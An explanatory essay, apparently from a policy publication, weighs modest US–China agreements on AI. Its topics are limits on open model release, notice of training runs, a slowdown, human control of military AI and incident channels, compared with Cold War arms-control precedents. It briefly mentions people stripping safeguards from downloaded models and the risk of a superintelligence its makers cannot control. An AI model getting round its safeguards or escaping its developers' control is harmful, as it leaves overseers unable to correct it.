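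A ban on publishing the most capable models would hurt China more than the United States. Leading American companies mostly run their best models on their own computers, where they can refuse a dangerous request or close a customer's account. Leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and use it in private. Open release has won Chinese models users around the world, and Beijing might see a ban as a way to protect American sales.

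Such a ban would be unusually easy to check, however. A company cannot publish a model in secret, and any government could download the published model and test it without sending inspectors into a data centre. But a breach would be permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. The two governments would therefore need to agree on a test that companies run before publication, and to leave a margin for abilities that users discover or add later.

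Biology is a more promising place to start than cyber operations. Neither country's power depends on letting the public design viruses, and biologists can agree on a fairly short list of especially dangerous knowledge. In cyber operations, by contrast, a government that stopped criminals from using a model that finds software flaws would also stop many hospitals and small firms that need to repair their systems from using it.

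States also tolerate some hackers because they are useful and easy to disown. AsiaOne reports that Bessent alleged "dangerous" Chinese models had played a part in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. That reasoning leads to more competition over cyber capabilities rather than an agreement to contain them.

In 2004, governments agreed through Security Council Resolution 1540 that every country must keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The resolution does not mention AI. The United States and China have not announced a joint rule on which AI models companies may publish.

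### Advance notice of large training runs

The agreement Daley uses as a test case would require each country to declare large training runs before starting them. Similarly, a 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. This makes a test less likely to be mistaken for an attack, though it does not limit how many missiles they may launch.

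A missile arrives within half an hour, so advance notice of a launch can prevent a disastrous mistake. A new AI model takes weeks or months to train and longer to put to military use, so notice of a training run would mainly help governments plan. It would be most valuable if officials had begun to fear that a rival was close to a decisive advantage.

Advance notice of large training runs could also speed up the race. If Washington learned that a Chinese company was about to start a run ten times larger than any before, it might push American companies to start an even larger one. But Washington would probably find out without notice too, and might then have to guess the run's size from satellite pictures and rumours. Cold War governments often guessed too high. In the late 1950s, American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the Soviets had only a handful of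 long-range missiles.

Companies would have to reveal something about their plans, but they could report to their own government, which would pass on only the size and date of each training run. Monitors might notice an undeclared run at one of the largest sites, but would have more trouble detecting one spread across small sites. The United States and China have no agreement of this kind.

### A slower pace

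In September 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as a precaution, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was scaling back too. ABC News reports that Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which he called a "significant national security risk".

On 30 November Amodei went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training of its next model. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

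In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. On those figures, a company would have to hold back for two to three weeks to postpone them by one day.

A forecast like this depends heavily on the model behind it, but there are clear reasons why the effect might be small. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and can run experiments on the chips it would have used for training, and other companies can keep training their own models. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared anyone will be, so the six weeks may still be useful if Anthropic's engineers fix a serious weakness in that time.

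Governments could get more from a delay, and the country that is ahead would lose less, if they agreed that all the leading companies in both countries would observe it. If American models are seven months ahead, as Finke assumes, and only American companies lost six weeks of progress, the lead would fall to about five and a half months, but it would not change if both sides lost six weeks. Both would lose some income from better models, though research could continue if the delay applied only to training.

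Neither government has offered such a pause. The Straits Times reports that Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Even a short pause would require him to tell American companies to stop and to believe that Chinese companies had stopped too. Monitors could check whether training had stopped at the biggest sites, but they could hardly check whether research had.

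### The candidates compared

| Limit | Main cost | Main benefit | Would others notice a breach? | Agreed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Automatic retaliation | People can catch false alarms | Almost certainly not | Statement by both leaders in 2024 |
| Human involvement in major military action | Little, unless "major" includes single strikes | Machines are less likely to escalate a clash | Rarely | An understanding, by the American account; no text |
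| Warnings of incidents | Embarrassment, clues to weaknesses | Accidents look less like attacks | Only if the harm crosses a border | A dialogue and a channel; "incident" not defined |
| Exchange of tests and research | Some secrets | Safer models in both countries | Partly | Bessent expected it; no published plan |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | Open release of some models | Fewer people able to attack either country | Yes, if a company publishes a model | Nothing specific to AI |
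| Notice of large training runs | Some commercial and military plans | Fewer surprises | Often, at the largest sites | Nothing |
| Slower development | Income, and perhaps a lead | More time for safety work | Training, partly; research, hardly | Nothing between governments |

The two governments have gone furthest on the limits that require them to give up the least, and most of these are also the ones where a breach is hardest to detect. This makes sense because a government does not need to watch its rival closely if it would keep the promise anyway.

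### Are such modest limits worth having?

Supporters do not claim that these agreements will stop the race. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. Officials who have met before know whom to call and what the other side means. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thinks working-level contacts and crisis channels could make good relations last longer than the personal diplomacy of two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

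The Cold War offers a good precedent for limiting dangerous military behavior without limiting the arms race itself. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at sea, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks. Their naval officers then met every year to go through complaints. By most accounts dangerous encounters became much rarer, although both navies went on building ships.

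The United States and China have had less success with the same idea. In 2014 and 2015 they agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. But in October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Chinese officials object to American patrols near their coast, and some have compared safety rules for those patrols to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. The Soviet navy, like the American navy, wanted to operate safely all over the world, whereas China may think that a little danger keeps Americans away.

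AI incidents look more like the Soviet case, since neither country gains if the other's systems get out of control. Military AI may look more like the Chinese case, because a weaker side may want its rival to worry about how its drones will behave.

Critics worry first that people who hear that the presidents have put humans in charge of military AI may wrongly think someone has dealt with the problem. The 1963 test ban may have had this effect. Governments show little sign of making the same mistake now. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Voters and legislators are more likely to relax, because they see only the headlines.

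The second worry is that one side will cheat, as Dodge and Hochberg expect China to do. How much cheating matters depends on the limit. Even if Washington learned that China had secretly automated its nuclear forces, it would not want to automate its own, and it would still want to test its models well and keep them from terrorists. But a country that keeps to a slowdown alone loses ground. Giving notice of training runs falls between these cases, because a country that reports honestly to a dishonest rival gives away information but can keep building.

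The critics' strongest point is that the limits leave the race untouched. Bessent himself told CNBC that human control of major operations had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the Shenzhen meeting. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

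Whether this is a serious fault depends on which danger one fears. Incident warnings and human control could prevent a war that neither side wants, but they would do almost nothing about a superintelligence that its makers cannot control, because they would not stop anyone from building it. For someone who thinks that is the main danger, the two most valuable limits are notice of training runs and a slower pace, and governments have not agreed to either.

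Supporters of small agreements reply that they lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, signed the test ban that August and reached SALT I nine years later. But the Cuban Missile Crisis had already frightened both governments, and that fear may explain all three agreements better than the idea that the first led to the others.

The record on AI is short and not very encouraging. The nuclear statement of 2024 used wording that both governments published. Two years later, the broader military understanding rests on one official's television interview. China has also broken off talks when relations worsened. It suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, four months before Xi and Biden made their statement in Lima. These events can support either side of the argument, since the dispute stopped the talks but did not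 prevent the leaders from agreeing on something both already wanted.
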